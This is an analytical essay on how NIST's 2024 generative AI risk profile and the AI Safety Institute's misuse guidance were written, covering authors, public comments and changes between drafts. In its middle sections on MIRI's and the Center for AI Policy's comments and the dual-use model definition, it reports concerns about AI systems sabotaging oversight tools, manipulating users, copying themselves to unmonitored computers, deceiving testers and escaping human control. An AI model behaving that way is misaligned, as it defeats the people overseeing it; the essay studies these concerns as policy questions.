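Ideas could have passed in either direction through these links. Tabassi had spent her career on measurement. Brookings (2025), the think tank she joined in March 2025, credits her with more than 25 years in the civil service and a widely used method for judging the quality of fingerprint images. On her appointment to the institute, she said she wanted it to produce "science-based, and empirically backed guidelines", which is close to the profile's rule that a risk needs existing empirical evidence. If this came down to one person's influence, my best reading is that she took NIST's habits into the institute more than she brought the safety community's concerns out of it.

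### What the authors have said about risk

Schwartz has said the most about which AI risks matter. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, an interview given after leaving NIST, Schwartz argued that the hardest risks come "less from what the tools can do" than from how people use them. One example is over-reliance. Most tests score a model's answers to set questions, but the danger of over-reliance depends on whether people check, accept or ignore those answers. Schwartz also criticised organisations that talk about AI systems as external forces, even though they configure these systems and are accountable for them.

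Someone with this view would be unlikely to rank loss of control near the top, because it is a worry about what a system might do once people can no longer correct it. When the interviewer asked about "increasingly autonomous systems", Schwartz discussed evaluation methods and did not address autonomy. That isn't a rejection of the concern, but it fits the profile, in which Human-AI Configuration, the entry that covers excessive trust, has the second-highest number of actions. Schwartz held similar views before ChatGPT existed, telling NIST when it revised its bias guide that "Context is everything".

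Hall works mostly on failures that have already happened. He is president of the board of the AI Incident Database, according to INFORMS's *Patrick Hall*, and the profile recommends this public collection of reports in several of its actions. In 2020 he co-wrote a checklist for responding to AI incidents. This background would probably make him comfortable with a rule that requires evidence of harm, though he has published little about dangers that have yet to occur.

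Brookings' *Elham Tabassi* describes her current research broadly, as preparing people and society for a future driven by AI. In a podcast on Audioboom, a speaker who is apparently Tabassi recalled that after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, NIST asked outside experts whether its new framework was already out of date. They replied that it was still relevant, but that NIST needed to learn about the risks "unique to this technology". The profile follows that advice by covering risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. If NIST had instead asked experts about the worst things AI might eventually do, it would have had a different starting point.

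The omission of loss of control probably reflects the authors' interests as well as the evidence rule. The best support for this is Schwartz's interview, which is one person's view from some time after the event.

### The working group's four topics

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the Generative AI Public Working Group on 22 June 2023. NIST asked for volunteers with technical expertise from the public and private sectors and gave them until 9 July to complete a form. The group worked through an online workspace, and members could choose to help write the profile. NIST also wanted the group to support its work on testing, including a public hacking event that summer, and later to explore uses of generative AI in health and climate.

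A safety researcher could have joined by filling in the form, and in a group of some 2,500 people a few probably did. NIST was also listening to AI companies with an interest in safety. On the day it launched the group, it released Tabassi's interview of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. But the nine people who led the group's work, including Schwartz and Stanley, presumably had much more say over the result than an ordinary volunteer.

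NIST limited the group to four topics:

- **Governance** covers an organisation's policies, roles and oversight, including its dealings with suppliers.
- **Content provenance** is the tracking of where data and generated content came from.
- **Pre-deployment testing** is the measurement of a system's performance and risks before release.
- **Incident disclosure** is the reporting of harm that AI systems have contributed to.

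NIST says in an appendix that the four themes emerged from its consultation, so the volunteers may have helped choose them. All four are ways of handling risk, and none gave members an obvious opportunity to argue about which risks were most serious.

The limit shaped the suggested actions much more than the list of risks. Provenance accounts for half of the actions on Information Integrity. Environmental damage has only four actions, and none of the topics deals directly with energy use. NIST also left out parts of the framework that the group had not worked on. The actions go from Govern 2.1, on roles and responsibilities, to Govern 3.2, on human oversight. They skip Govern 2.3, which makes executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, but this is not evidence that NIST thought executives unimportant.

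Incident disclosure favours harms that have already occurred. NIST defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system contributes to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of rights. A model that deceived its testers in a laboratory but hurt nobody would not meet this definition, though an organisation might record it as a near miss, as NIST also recommends. The governance actions have a similar limit, since NIST advises protecting whistleblowers who report lawbreaking or an "empirically well-substantiated" risk to public safety. An engineer with a plausible but untested worry about the next model might not qualify.

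Testing is the topic closest to the safety community's own work, but NIST approached it differently from that community. In the profile's appendix, NIST warns that a model which passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable in that profession, and that laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary use. It recommends small user studies, field tests under realistic conditions, and red-teaming by members of the public as well as specialists. This approach resembles that of ARIA, the programme Schwartz was then leading. In *Assessing AI's risks and impacts*, Bracy describes ARIA as an effort to measure how systems work in real-world contexts.

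A tester from METR or Apollo Research would more often ask what a model could do if someone pushed it to its limits, or if it had reason to hide its abilities. Field tests answer that poorly because most users never push a model that far. An organisation with enough money could do both kinds of testing, but the profile gives far more guidance on field tests.

NIST had little time to broaden its approach. Bajak reported in *Insider Q&A* that Tabassi had a small team and tight deadlines, whereas the framework had followed many months of study.

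### The 2023 framework and catastrophic risk

The framework offers an earlier baseline, because NIST finished it about nine months before anyone announced the US institute. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Such systems are:

- valid and reliable, so that they do their intended job consistently
- safe for people, property and the environment
- secure and resilient, so that they withstand attacks and faults
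- accountable and transparent, with information about them available to the people who deal with them
- explainable and interpretable, so that people can understand how they work and what their output means
- protective of privacy
- fair, with harmful bias kept in check

The framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI are mostly qualities of a good product, so they fit deliberate misuse poorly. A model that gives a terrorist correct instructions may be valid, reliable and easy to interpret. In the profile, NIST matched each of the twelve risks to some of these characteristics, and it matched CBRN to "Safe" and "Explainable and Interpretable" but not to "Secure and Resilient". Loss of control would fit more easily, since the framework's discussion of safety mentions being able to shut down or modify systems that depart from their intended behaviour.

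The framework also advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that poses an unacceptable risk until they can manage that risk. Its examples of unacceptable risk include severe harm that is already occurring and cases where "catastrophic risks are present".

NIST adapted this passage in the profile's action GV-1.3-006, which repeats the framework's examples almost word for word but ends with "large-scale risks could occur" in place of the phrase about catastrophe. The new wording is milder but broader, because it includes risks that are not yet present. The action also adds harm to democratic processes to the list of concerns. Under the next action, organisations should devise a plan to halt development or deployment, whereas under the framework they should halt it. Tabassi was the framework's lead author and contributed to the profile, so a change of personnel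 can't fully explain the difference. The evidence rule may explain it better, since a drafter who applied it would hesitate to use the word "catastrophic".

Safety researchers had tried to influence the framework while NIST was writing it. Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* in 2022 and offered it to NIST for the framework's first version. The paper dealt specifically with events that could be catastrophic for society. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, later led the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, also sent NIST comments.

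It is harder to say whether any of them supplied the passage about stopping. NIST's concept paper of December 2021, which came out before the Berkeley guidance, mentioned catastrophic risks to society and the alignment of ever more powerful AI systems. "Alignment" was then a term used mainly by the safety community. NIST wrote the paper after a public request for information, so the idea could easily have come from a reply. But engineers in many industries shut down equipment that poses an intolerable danger, and NIST could have borrowed the advice from them.

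The safety community had therefore taken part in NIST's work before either institute existed, and it probably had some influence on the framework's language on catastrophe. The contact continued when Newman joined the US institute's consortium and spoke at NIST's September 2024 symposium, on the same day as Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. The symposium came too late to affect the profile, but it suggests that NIST's AI staff had ordinary working relationships with people from that community.

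### What the order asked for

Biden's order required NIST to produce a document on generative AI to accompany the framework. This settled the profile's form and broad audience before drafting began, so Autio, Schwartz and the others could not have turned it into a study of a few extreme dangers.

The order as a whole did address loss of control. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model gives three examples of serious risk: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. NIST quotes this definition in the profile's first footnote but stops before the risks. The footnote only needed to explain what kind of model the profile covered, so NIST may have shortened the quotation for convenience. The order also assigned separate guidance on dual-use models, and the drafters could reasonably have left those risks to that guidance.

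"Without safety-community staff" is a fair description of the profile's authors, as far as their biographies show, although Tabassi's second post makes this less clear. It doesn't describe their advisers, since the working group was open to all and Apollo Research was among those who sent NIST comments on the 2024 draft. It doesn't describe the order either, which included the safety community's most distinctive concern, AI escaping human control. NIST's drafters had met that idea in the order, in the UK-commissioned report and probably in their own consultations. They left it out knowingly, because of their rule, their instructions or their own priorities. A lack of contact with people who worry about it is not a good explanation.

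## Public comments on the draft and what NIST changed

NIST published a draft of the profile for public comment on 29 April 2024. The comments help in judging the baseline because several safety organisations told NIST what they thought was missing. Comparing the draft with the final version shows which of their requests NIST accepted.

The formal notice in the Federal Register (2024) came out on 7 May with a deadline of 2 June, which gave readers of the notice under four weeks to comment. NIST lists 82 submissions and dates 62 of them to the closing day, a Sunday. It also lists four late ones, the last from the telecoms association USTelecom on 26 June.

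### Who commented

| Type of submitter | Submissions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27 | Amazon, IBM, Lockheed Martin |
| Trade associations and other industry groups | 13 | American Bankers Association; three music industry bodies writing jointly |
| Private individuals | 13 | One anonymous; one who wrote twice |
| AI safety organisations | 9 | FAR AI, Conjecture |
| Civil society groups | 7 | Data & Society, Queer in AI |
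| Universities | 6 | Stanford, Syracuse |
| Standards and professional bodies | 3 | Society of Actuaries |
| Public authorities | 2 | Tennessee's attorney general, with 13 states |
| Unclear from the name | 2 | Security Practice Group |

Companies and industry groups sent nearly half of the submissions, and nine safety organisations sent about one in nine. Apollo Research, METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commented on or just before the last day. The other six were the Future of Life Institute; FAR AI, a research non-profit; Conjecture, a London company founded to work on AI safety; Control AI, a campaign group; the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford; and the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for AI legislation. A stricter or looser definition of the safety community would change that count by a few. A looser one could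 include Johns Hopkins University, whose comment came from biosecurity specialists who worry about some of the same disasters.

Some of these organisations had been in touch with NIST before it wrote the draft. The Centre for the Governance of AI belonged to the US institute's consortium and had answered NIST's request for information that winter. Apollo Research also responded to the request, arguing that "auditing" would probably mean something different for the most capable models than for other AI products.

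### What the safety organisations wanted

MIRI made the most specific proposal for a new risk in its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024). It asked for a separate category called misalignment, meaning the risk from an AI system whose objectives or behaviour do not match what people value, intend or expect. Its example from existing models was sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what it expects they want to hear. MIRI conceded that AI systems in 2024 lacked many of the abilities that would make misalignment dangerous. It expected later systems to have them, and warned that such systems might sabotage the tools people use to oversee them, manipulate users, or copy themselves to unmonitored computers.

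MIRI also drafted actions for the category and sorted them under the framework's four functions, so that NIST could have added them directly. Testers would run exercises that assumed the system itself was working against the safeguards. A developer whose system could cause large-scale harm would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe, and could not assume that a risk was small if it was hard to measure. MIRI noted that a company may have strong financial reasons to keep a dangerous system running, and wanted a plan for switching it off anyway.

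In a post written the week after the draft came out, the Center for AI Policy argued that no list of generative AI's harms was complete without "at least mentioning takeover risk", the danger that AI systems permanently escape human control and pursue their own goals at people's expense. It reasoned that a model that can write an essay can also write a plan, which is most of what an agent needs. It predicted that AI agents would be as common as chatbots within a few years and urged NIST to cover their particular risks.

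*Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed six additions: labour automation, persuasion and deception, accidents, collective failure, loss of control, and election interference. Collective failure here means harm that builds up because many organisations use the same model. For example, if hundreds of employers screen job applicants with the same biased model, the people it marks down are disadvantaged at all of them.

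Loss of control was one of six requests in this comment, which came from an organisation usually counted in the safety community. Some of the others could have come from trade unionists or election officials. The requests were therefore broader than under the baseline, where the safety community would push a government document towards a few extreme dangers.

Outside the formal process, a reader also complained in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *NIST seeks comments on draft AI guidance documents* that NIST was far too relaxed about weapons. The reader said NIST had relied on a RAND study without mentioning that the study covered only models that people use through a company's servers. The company can monitor and block users of those models, but nobody can do that once a model is free to download. The reader also asked whether NIST tended to take good comments into account.

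### The disagreement about weapons

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to rename the draft's "CBRN Information" risk "CBRN Capabilities". It thought the original category was too broad because it would cover general facts about the anthrax bacterium, which is a known weapon but also occurs in nature. It also thought the category was too narrow, because AI might supply more than information. A model could tutor a novice through the practical difficulties of laboratory work, or direct laboratory robots that make a pathogen from scratch. The center suggested treating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities separately, since biological design tools were advancing much faster than anything comparable for nuclear weapons. It thought NIST should give priority to AI that made it much easier to bring back viruses that are extinct or exist only in laboratories,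 and to AI that helped create new viruses able to start a pandemic.

Hugging Face (2024), which runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same OpenAI and RAND studies that NIST had used. It judged the realistic threat from current technology to be low because attackers also need materials and laboratory skill. It praised NIST's proposed actions and asked for no change to the entry.

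The Johns Hopkins center had looked at the OpenAI study more closely. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of planning a biological attack, although the differences were not statistically significant. That result, from a small study, leaves open whether GPT-4 gives a modest benefit or none. The center added that nobody had published tests of a language model trained specifically on virology papers, or of one combined with a design tool. It also noted that MIT researchers had spent only $200 on computing to strip the virology safeguards from Llama-2-70B, which Meta lets people download.

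The two comments conflict less than they seem to, because Hugging Face was describing 2024 and the Johns Hopkins center was mostly describing what might follow. Hugging Face also had a business interest in the openness that worried the center. Evaluations in 2025 have since supported the center's view of the direction of change.

NIST made some of the changes the center wanted. The final name is "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and the definition now includes "design capabilities". But NIST kept its finding that language models gave minimal help, and it kept the four kinds of weapon together. The center had also objected that the phrase "dangerous biological materials" was poorly defined, and NIST replaced it with the still vaguer "dangerous materials or agents". NIST also softened one sentence. In the draft, it wrote that people should "carefully" monitor how far models could help plan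 weapons and what tools the models could reach. In the final version, it wrote that monitoring these things "would" improve assessments of the risk.

The center's complaint about the suggested actions was only partly fair. It cited four actions on weapons information in training data and concluded that NIST had concentrated on a single stage of development. But Hugging Face pointed to actions in the same draft on monitoring how people used models and on studying realistic threats.

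### Requests from industry and civil society

The SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, mostly wanted a shorter and more selective document. NIST had marked parts of the draft as "foundational", meaning the minimum an organisation should do, and the SIIA counted more than 315 actions in those parts. It argued that a company using a custom-built model internally does not face the same risks as one that offers a chatbot to the public, and that small firms could not manage the full set. It asked NIST to separate the duties of developers from those of their customers, and to stop treating outside audits as essential, since there were no agreed standards for them.

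Others agreed about the length. Murray and colleagues asked NIST to divide the actions into core and non-core, because the existing mark still left several hundred actions. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, wanted the actions broken into small steps that a team could finish and tick off. Gamboa (2024) also reported in the company's summary, *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile*, that Credo had already built the draft into its product. Businesses were evidently prepared to use the document as a checklist, some of them before it was finished.

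Civil society groups worried more about the advice itself. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation, asked NIST to treat generative AI's risks as extensions of AI's general risks, and to add the risk of data degradation, the gradual spoiling of training data as more of the internet's text and images come from AI. Hugging Face described the same problem in its remarks on confabulation, where false output ends up online and later models learn from it. NIST did not add the risk, though the final version includes an action on checking that training data does not contain too much AI-generated material.

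*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2024) made the unusual request that NIST worry less about a risk, in this case copyright. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology and free expression, argued that companies would overspend on copyright without any encouragement, because they can lose money in a copyright lawsuit but usually not over a biased answer. Companies that avoided every doubtful source would then train on narrower data, and their models would represent fewer kinds of people. Garcia wanted the profile to warn of this and to accept a legal review of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, as a proper safeguard. NIST's final definition of the intellectual property risk mentions fair use only in brackets.

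The National Fair Housing Alliance and the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, which oppose discrimination in housing and lending, sent a joint comment on 31 May. The draft already had an entry on bias, so such groups could argue about how NIST described their concern, while MIRI and the Center for AI Policy had to argue for adding an entry on theirs.

Content provenance drew several objections. The SIIA thought the technology too immature for NIST to endorse particular methods. Murray and colleagues made a similar point about watermarks, and EPIC warned that labels and watermarks would not work well without other measures. Garcia added that tracking could expose private information about the people who made the content. NIST's own draft report on synthetic content acknowledged many of these limits. Even so, provenance remained prominent in the suggested actions, presumably because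 it was one of the working group's four topics. Like the safety organisations, these commenters made reasonable objections that had little effect.

### What changed between the draft and the final version

The draft also had twelve risks. NIST changed four of the names and rewrote at least five of the definitions.

| Draft name | Final name | Change in content | Related comment |
|---|---|---|---|
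| CBRN Information | CBRN Information or Capabilities | Adds design capabilities | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked for "CBRN Capabilities" |
| Dangerous or Violent Recommendations | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Adds hateful and stereotyping content | Murray and colleagues noted an overlap with toxicity |
| Environmental | Environmental Impacts | Covers running models as well as training them | Hugging Face asked for this |
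| Human-AI Configuration | Human-AI Configuration | Drops misaligned goals and deception by models | MIRI wanted misalignment to have its own entry |
| Toxicity, Bias, and Homogenization | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Loses toxicity | Murray and colleagues suggested limiting it to inequality and discrimination |

The table shows that NIST's changes often matched a request, but a match does not prove the request caused the change. Several people may have made the same point, and NIST's staff may have noticed the problem themselves. The environmental change is one of the clearer cases. KPMG's *NIST Draft AI Guidance, Report, and Global Plan* (2024), a summary for the accounting firm's clients, describes the draft's environmental risk as one of training models. Hugging Face objected to this focus on training, and the final definition refers to "training or operating" them.

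NIST's largest change was to cut the number of suggested actions from more than 400, according to Hogan Lovells' *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance*, to 212. Measure 1.1, which is about choosing how to measure risks, went from at least eighteen actions to nine. NIST also dropped the "foundational" mark. These changes are much closer to what the SIIA wanted than to what MIRI wanted, although safety researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI had also complained about the length.

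Industry also asked NIST to tie the risks to the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The SIIA did this for eleven of the twelve risks, leaving out only environmental damage, and the final version lists characteristics under each risk. The idea may equally have come from inside the drafting team, since Patrick Hall was one of the profile's eight contributors and *Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (Hall and Atherton, 2024) matched the draft's risks to the same characteristics. That paper also includes two five-step scales, for how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, which the final profile lacks. It advises automated tests alone for low-risk systems and experiments with people for high-risk ones. NIST left its readers to rank the risks, although it had a method for doing so close at hand.

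Two smaller edits concern the safety community more directly. Murray and colleagues asked NIST to give more prominence to an action on setting minimum standards that a system must meet before release. NIST moved it from third place under Govern 4.3 to Govern 1.3, on risk tolerance, beside the plans for halting development. They also noticed that an action on using hostile role-play to find unforeseen failures was labelled "Unknowns", which was not one of the twelve risks. NIST changed the label to Information Security, which is on the list but describes the purpose of the exercise less well.

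### How misaligned goals dropped out

The draft's entry on Human-AI Configuration mentioned misalignment. MIRI quotes it as including "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", and KPMG's summary uses nearly the same phrase. Murray and colleagues objected that the entry lumped "deceptive model capabilities" together with people's aversion to automation, which shows that it also covered deception by AI systems. The final definition covers only problems on the human side and no longer includes systems with the wrong goals.

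MIRI had itself proposed taking misalignment out of that entry, although the change looks like NIST removing the safety community's main concern. MIRI suggested keeping aversion to algorithms, excessive reliance, inappropriate anthropomorphism and emotional entanglement there, and NIST's final definition has the same four in nearly the same words. MIRI wanted the rest to go into a new category, which NIST did not create. MIRI's comment may therefore have helped to remove the only phrase in the list of risks that MIRI could have built on.

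The similar wording is not strong evidence for this. MIRI was probably repeating items already in the draft, so anyone who deleted misaligned goals and deception would have produced a similar list. Murray and colleagues had also advised NIST to split this entry because its parts needed different remedies, and an editor could have acted on that advice without any view about AI escaping control.

Either way, it complicates the baseline. The April draft predates the public comments, yet it contained more about misalignment than the version NIST published after nine safety organisations had commented. The phrase may have come from a volunteer in the working group or from a response to the earlier request for information, and the safety community had access to both channels, but NIST's staff at least left it in the April draft.

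### Why NIST refused

Lack of time is the simplest explanation. NIST had less than eight weeks for the revision, and its editorial board approved the text the day before publication. Most of the contributors also had other work. Tabassi's briefing that June lists Schwartz, Hall and Jain on the ARIA team, and three others were finishing the standards plan. The final text has signs of a rush. NIST refers readers to Appendix B for tables matching the risks to the framework's characteristics, but Appendix B is the list of references.

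Adding a new category would have been a lot of work for eight weeks, even with MIRI's draft actions to copy from. It would have needed a definition, a discussion, actions, labels throughout the tables and agreement from everyone who had to approve the document. But lack of time does not explain why NIST removed the mention of misaligned goals, since leaving it in would have been quicker.

The evidence rule, which limits the profile to risks with existing empirical support, explains more. NIST may have written or sharpened it in response to the comments. Murray and colleagues advised NIST to define the scope of its list, including how far into the future it looked, which they would have had little reason to do if the draft had already set a clear limit. MIRI also argued for its new category without mentioning such a rule. If NIST used the rule to clarify the scope, the rule also served as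 a response to the request to add loss of control.

The rule still left NIST some choice. Takeover, as the Center for AI Policy described it, would fail the test, but sycophancy would pass, because researchers had measured it in chatbots that people were using. NIST could have left out takeover and written a modest entry on systems that pursue something other than what their users want.

NIST's authors may have thought misalignment less important than the other twelve subjects. The refusal alone is weak evidence for this, because NIST refused every new category that these comments proposed, including labour automation, accidents and data degradation, even though there was plenty of research on jobs. The twelve risks had come out of a long consultation, as Murray and colleagues acknowledged, and NIST may not have wanted to reopen the list. The deletion is better evidence, because an author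 who cared about misaligned goals would probably have moved the phrase elsewhere in the document, as someone did for toxicity.

The safety organisations could reasonably complain that NIST's approach makes the gap permanent. Companies were already turning the draft into a checklist, and companies that work from a checklist do not test for what it omits. If few companies look for misalignment, little evidence of it will accumulate, and a rule that requires evidence will keep excluding misalignment. MIRI addressed this problem when it advised against treating an unmeasured risk as a small one.

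The best reply is that NIST was writing for hospitals, banks and town councils as well as for AI developers. MIRI said that the actions it proposed applied mainly to powerful systems that could harm society as a whole, and a hospital that buys a chatbot can do almost nothing about such systems. The separate guidance on dual-use models suited those actions better. The Center for AI Policy expected many companies to ignore the voluntary profile and wanted Congress to pass laws instead, so by its own account another line in the profile would not have achieved much.

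This reply is a good defence of leaving out MIRI's actions. It is a less convincing defence of leaving out the risk of misaligned goals, because a hospital can do almost nothing about nuclear weapons either, and NIST put those on the first page of the list. A sentence on misaligned goals would have placed no burden on the hospital.

Some of the missing evidence has since appeared. In July 2026, METR wrote that AI agents sometimes take sophisticated actions that go against what people intended, and proposed ways for outsiders to investigate them. In September its president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face and about wider patterns in the risks from AI agents. If NIST revised the profile now, it could add misalignment without changing its rule.

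## The US AI Safety Institute's misuse guidance, issued the same day

On 26 July 2024, the day NIST published the profile, the U.S. AI Safety Institute issued a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024; NIST AI 800-1), its guide for companies that build the most capable AI models. The draft is the closest comparison for the profile because a different office of the same agency wrote it under the same presidential order. If recruits from the safety community changed what NIST worried about, the change should be easiest to see in this draft.

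### What the guidance covers

The institute defined misuse risk as "a risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm". It named four kinds of harm: help with CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, "deception and obfuscation", and sexual images of children or of real people who did not consent. The guidance covers dual-use foundation models and is mainly for the companies that first develop them, whereas NIST wrote the profile for anyone who builds, buys or uses generative AI.

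The institute left out bias, discrimination and hallucination, and referred readers to the framework and the profile for those. In an endnote, it also excluded small specialised models and accidental harm to public safety.

The guidance has seven objectives, which the institute broke down into 21 practices. Suppose a company is planning a new model and worries that it could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under the guidance, the company would:

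1. **Anticipate the risk.** Before training the model, it describes the likely attacker, the task and the abilities that would help, and estimates the new model's abilities from those of similar models.
2. **Make a plan.** It decides how much risk is unacceptable, and works out what security and safeguards it will need.
3. **Prevent theft.** It protects the model's weights, and changes or halts development if a thief could take them too easily.
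4. **Measure the risk.** It tests the model and has outside experts try to get past the safeguards, allowing for any advantage a real attacker would have over them.
5. **Decide on release.** It releases the model only if the risk is within its limit, preferably with a margin.
6. **Watch for misuse.** It monitors use, responds to incidents and promises not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith.
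7. **Report.** It publishes its methods and results where this is safe.

NIST kept speculative risks from future systems out of the profile, while the institute told developers to estimate the dangers of models that did not yet exist. The institute also suggested a larger margin of safety for risks that are "more severe or less certain". But it guarded against overstating these dangers, warning that cheap tests may suggest abilities that realistic trials fail to confirm, that attackers may already have better tools, and that controls on physical materials may matter more than anything a developer does.

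This difference may come from the audience. A company about to train a model has to decide before there is any evidence about the model, while a hospital can wait for evidence. But the approach is also typical of safety researchers. The institute's endnotes cite the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and METR's advice on how much a model may improve after its developer has tested it. The safety community's influence on this draft is therefore easier to see in the methods than in the list of harms.

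### The twelve risks against the guidance

The table compares the profile's twelve risks with the July 2024 draft. "Covered" means the institute dealt with the main harm in the profile's entry for that risk.

| Risk in the profile | In the misuse guidance | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Covered | Among the named harms, but without specialised design tools |
| Confabulation | Absent | Excluded by name, as hallucination |
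| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Partly covered | Only where someone deliberately uses a model to endanger the public |
| Data Privacy | Absent | Privacy appears only as a limit on monitoring users |
| Environmental Impacts | Absent | |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Absent | Excluded by name |
| Human-AI Configuration | Absent | |
| Information Integrity | Partly covered | "Deception and obfuscation", with no practices specific to it |
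| Information Security | Covered | Cyberattacks made with AI, theft of models and ways around safeguards |
| Intellectual Property | Absent | |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Covered | Sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent |
| Value Chain and Component Integration | Partly covered | What developers should tell the companies that use their models |

The institute covered three of the profile's 12 risks, partly covered another three and left out six. Two of the three it covered, weapons and cyberattack, are what one would expect from an office with safety researchers. The third, abusive sexual imagery, is not a typical concern of safety researchers and has only 14 suggested actions in the profile. Yet the institute put it in the opening paragraph of its guidance and told developers to consider it alongside weapons.

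The profile is broader than the guidance in one respect, because its CBRN entry covers chemical and biological design tools while the guidance covers only large general models. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment from the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked the institute to state that parts of the guidance might also suit design tools. They also found the definition of a dual-use model hard to apply. They estimated that at least 180 published models met its measurable criteria, but thought that few if any posed a serious risk.

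Neither document covers loss of control. The institute quoted in full the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which includes the example of a model that evades human control through deception. But the corresponding item in the institute's own list of harms is that models could "aid deception and obfuscation", which suggests a person using a model to deceive others. The definition of misuse also requires a human wrongdoer, so the guidance would not cover a model that deceived its overseers without anyone prompting it, however dangerous it was.

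The profile's omission of loss of control is therefore weak evidence that it was written without safety staff, because an office that had such staff also left the topic out of its guidance the same day.

### The comments and the second draft

MIRI had asked for a new category on misalignment in its comment on the profile, but MIRI (2024) accepted that the second document covered only misuse and looked forward to later guidance on accidents and misalignment. It added that the risks overlap, because a criminal who gets hold of a powerful model may skip security precautions or use it to speed up unsafe AI development. *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the lobby group Center for AI Policy, called misalignment "equally important" and asked NIST either to expand the guidance or to write a separate guide. Both groups probably found the omission easier to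 accept in a document about misuse than in the profile, whose list of twelve risks looks complete.

MIRI's sharper criticism was that the institute sounded too confident about measurement. It warned that tests could create a false sense of security, and it wanted companies to state their own limits as numbers and have outsiders review them. For example, a company might refuse any release with more than a one in 1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. MIRI acknowledged that nobody had a good way to calculate such a probability, so for the most severe risks it repeated its request for a positive case for safety, this time assessed by independent experts.

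Civil liberties groups objected more strongly to the scope, arguing instead that it was too narrow. CDT and Data & Society (2024), both members of the institute's consortium, argued that people can deliberately misuse a model's biases, for instance to produce material that promotes violence against minorities. They also argued that protecting people from abusive imagery requires knowing whom it harms. Such images mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people, and some automatic filters already remove a disproportionate number of harmless pictures of LGBTQ+ people. They said that by leaving out bias, the institute risked telling developers to care less about it.

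The point about imagery is persuasive, because a filter that doesn't protect the main victims is a bad safeguard even by the institute's own aims. The general complaint is weaker, because NIST's profile, published the same day, includes 57 actions on bias.

University researchers mostly wanted better evidence. Stanford HAI (2024) reported that only three of 14 major developers tested for intentional harm in a way that outsiders could reproduce. Princeton CITP (2024) asked the institute to consider AI agents that carry out attacks. It also asked the institute to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what existing tools already allow, as NIST had done in the profile's weapons entry.

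In January 2025 the institute published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), more than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. In the second, the institute put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the guidance for developers who let anyone download their models, and added advice for other companies in the supply chain. It also added appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of the alliance's recommendations.

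MIRI may have had some effect on the tone. In the second draft, the institute called safeguards "often brittle" and conceded in a footnote that some objectives might be unachievable given the state of the science. But MIRI did not get the wider scope it hoped for, because the institute still excluded accidental harm. The institute also removed "deception and obfuscation" from the harms in its introduction, much as NIST had removed misaligned goals from the profile's list of risks. It dropped the sentence that excluded bias, discrimination and hallucination, but did not add those subjects.

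The guidance seems never to have become final. The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had promised a final version by the end of 2024 in an interview at the think tank CSIS, *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). NIST instead took comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order, and a new order (Federal Register, 2025) had required officials to review everything agencies had done under it. Werner's company blog post, *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), updated in March 2026, still describes the document as a draft.

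### The institute's leaders

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Kelly and Elham Tabassi in February 2024, and NIST announced five more leaders in April.

| Leader | Post | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House economic policy; earlier helped to build a start-up |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Measurement science at NIST |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment research at OpenAI; testing of advanced models |
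| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Management of government research programmes |
| Mara Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Management at the Commerce Department |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Political theory at Stanford University |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | AI policy at the White House |

Christiano is the only one of the seven whose career was mainly in the safety community. According to the Commerce Department's release, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, he had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and started a project to test advanced models independently, which became part of METR. He also helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Most chatbots depend on this method, so he was a leading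 AI engineer as well as a safety researcher.

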